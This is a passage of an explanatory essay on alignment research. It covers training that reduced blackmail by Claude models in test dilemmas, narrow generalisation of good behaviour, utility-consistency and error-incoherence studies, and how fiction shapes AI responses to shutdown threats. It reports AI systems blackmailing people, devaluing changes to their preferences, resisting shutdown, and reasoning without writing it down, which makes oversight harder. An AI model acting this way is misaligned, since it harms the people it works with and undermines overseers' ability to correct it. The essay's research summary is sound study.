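| Refusing to misbehave in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing in such dilemmas and explaining the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
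| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the surprising one, because the training examples showed Claude only talking about a user's problem, while in the test Claude had the problem and could act. Dung's professor of moral philosophy can give excellent advice without following it, but training Sonnet 4 to give better advice also improved its conduct.

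In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, almost as often as before training. So training a model to advise people, even about ethics, can leave its own conduct almost unchanged.

Documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, also helped. In one experiment, they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least the kind Kutasov and colleagues tried, which was aimed at making models harmless.

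### Good behaviour in one place only

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score on the test without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. A model can therefore refuse to blackmail people without behaving well in general, even though the two usually go together in humans.

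A model's good conduct can depend on what the AI is called. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". This gap was still present in Opus 4.5.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, reported that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one team's overall judgement, not the result of a single experiment, but the team has access to models much newer than Sonnet 4. Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the success of the advice training, which Kutasov and colleagues singled out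 because it generalised unusually well.

Lindsey also noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If this trend continues, it will become harder to tell from a model's explanations whether training has changed its character or only its answers.

Training on 6,000 bad answers about cars corrupted GPT-4o, while training on about 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave barely improved Sonnet 4. These results don't establish that bad behavior spreads more easily than good behavior, because the two experiments used different models and different tests, and 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect of training on insecure code.

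How far a model generalises a lesson seems to depend partly on what it learnt earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning for good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. The same examples of conduct can therefore fit more than one character, much as two employees might follow the same expenses rule, one from honesty and the other from fear of the auditors.

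### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

A model can have a recognisable character without pursuing any one goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a consistent ranking of possible outcomes, which is closer to a goal than character is. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 23 models many pairs of these and told them to choose one from each pair, replying with only "A" or "B".

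Because models sometimes change their answers, Mazeika and colleagues asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options and pooled the results. They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the model prefers it, using this formula:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

- P(x over y) is the probability that the model chooses x when the alternative is y.
- μₓ and μᵧ are the average utilities of the two outcomes.
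- σₓ and σᵧ describe how much those utilities vary from one occasion to the next.
- Φ turns the result into a probability, using the normal or "bell" curve.

Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property rights have an average utility of 0, and both values of σ are 1. The model should then choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time. If both values of σ are 0.5, it should choose the parrot about 92 per cent of the time.

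A model's preferences are consistent if one set of utilities predicts its choices well. The fit improved as models got larger, and circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer. They occurred less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models, whereas a model that chose between each pair at random would produce them in a quarter of triples.

Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from the goal-preservation argument. But Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

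The consistency is limited evidence that the models have preferences. Requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" leaves no option for indifference, so the format may create some of the preferences it is meant to measure. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

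The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many comparisons that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they add that it may deny any such preference if asked directly. They think the calculation reveals hidden values. The mismatch between the calculation and the direct answer could also be evidence that the model has no settled view.

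Preferences can also be consistent without serving a single goal. Someone could rank 500 holidays without contradicting herself and still not devote her life to any of them. A mind that cared moderately about a thousand things would have consistent preferences, just as the paperclip machine would.

### Do their mistakes point the same way?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is scatter. Sohl-Dickstein, who had questioned the assumption of "supercoherence", was one of the researchers. Their formula is:

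error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 if all the error comes from scatter.

Bathroom scales are a simple example. Suppose that someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on each of four scales many times.

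| Readings, in kilograms | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 71 half the time, 75 half the time | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 67 half the time, 73 half the time | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 69 half the time, 71 half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last scale is the best of the four and has the highest possible error-incoherence. A high incoherence score therefore means only that a system's remaining errors have no consistent direction, not that the system is bad.

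Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The pattern therefore did not arise only because harder questions take longer.

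As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed equally incoherent or became more so, but that trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they learnt what to aim for sooner than they learnt to pursue it consistently. Of the study's experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a system pursues one goal, but the goal was extremely simple.

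The study has an important limit as evidence about the paperclip machine. Measuring bias requires a right answer, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought training had aimed at roughly the right thing, whereas the paperclip machine's training or programming aims at the wrong thing. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate in such cases as models improve. A wrong answer about chemistry is also little evidence of what a model would do with a factory.

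Scatter is also sometimes easy to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 left about a thirty-second of it. But an agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

### Two kinds of consistency

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent, while Hägele and colleagues found that greater size often did not remove inconsistency. These results are compatible because they concern different things.

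| | *Utility Engineering* | *The Hot Mess of AI* |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers compared | Choices between many different outcomes | Repeated attempts at the same task |
| Is there a right answer? | No | Yes, for the main measure |
| Typical response | One letter | A long chain of reasoning or actions |
| What counts as consistent | Choices that fit a single ranking | Errors that go in the same direction |

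A person can have settled tastes in painting and still make random mistakes in a long sum. The results also differ partly because the methods do. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter replies, and models' answers vary least when they reason briefly. They also pooled repeated answers, which removes some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure.

A paperclip machine would need both kinds of consistency. It would have to rank outcomes by the number of paperclips and keep acting on that ranking through years of planning and building. Neither study found a model with both kinds, although the studies only covered models from 2025 or earlier.

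### The influence of human text

All these models learnt from enormous amounts of human writing, so some traits may go together in them only because people write about those traits together. Under a similar theory from Anthropic, the persona selection model, humanlike behaviour is the default result of current training, and Anthropic's developers wouldn't know how to produce an assistant without it.

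There is some direct evidence for this. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. In fiction, characters who give dangerous advice often also want to rule the world, and a model could learn that association even if the two traits have no deeper connection. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, which also suggests that part of the bundle existed before fine-tuning.

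But the data can't be the whole explanation. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the villain documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the examples, or something about the way models write, must matter too.

One way to separate the two explanations would be to change the training data and see whether the bundle changes. Kutasov and colleagues, who did a little of this, suspect that models had learnt from science fiction how an AI is supposed to behave when someone threatens to shut it down. Adding about 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour considerably, so that association, at least, was not a requirement of intelligence.

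As with the gaps among Raup's shells, the absence of a combination of traits from the language models seen so far doesn't show that it is impossible. Today's assistants were all first trained on similar text, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of larger models resemble one another more closely, which they tentatively attributed to that shared text. Such models are only a small part of the range of possible minds, and the orthogonality thesis requires only one suitable design somewhere in that range. Someone who wanted a machine with no trace of human values would probably have to train it on something other than human writing, and it is not clear how such a machine would learn to persuade people.
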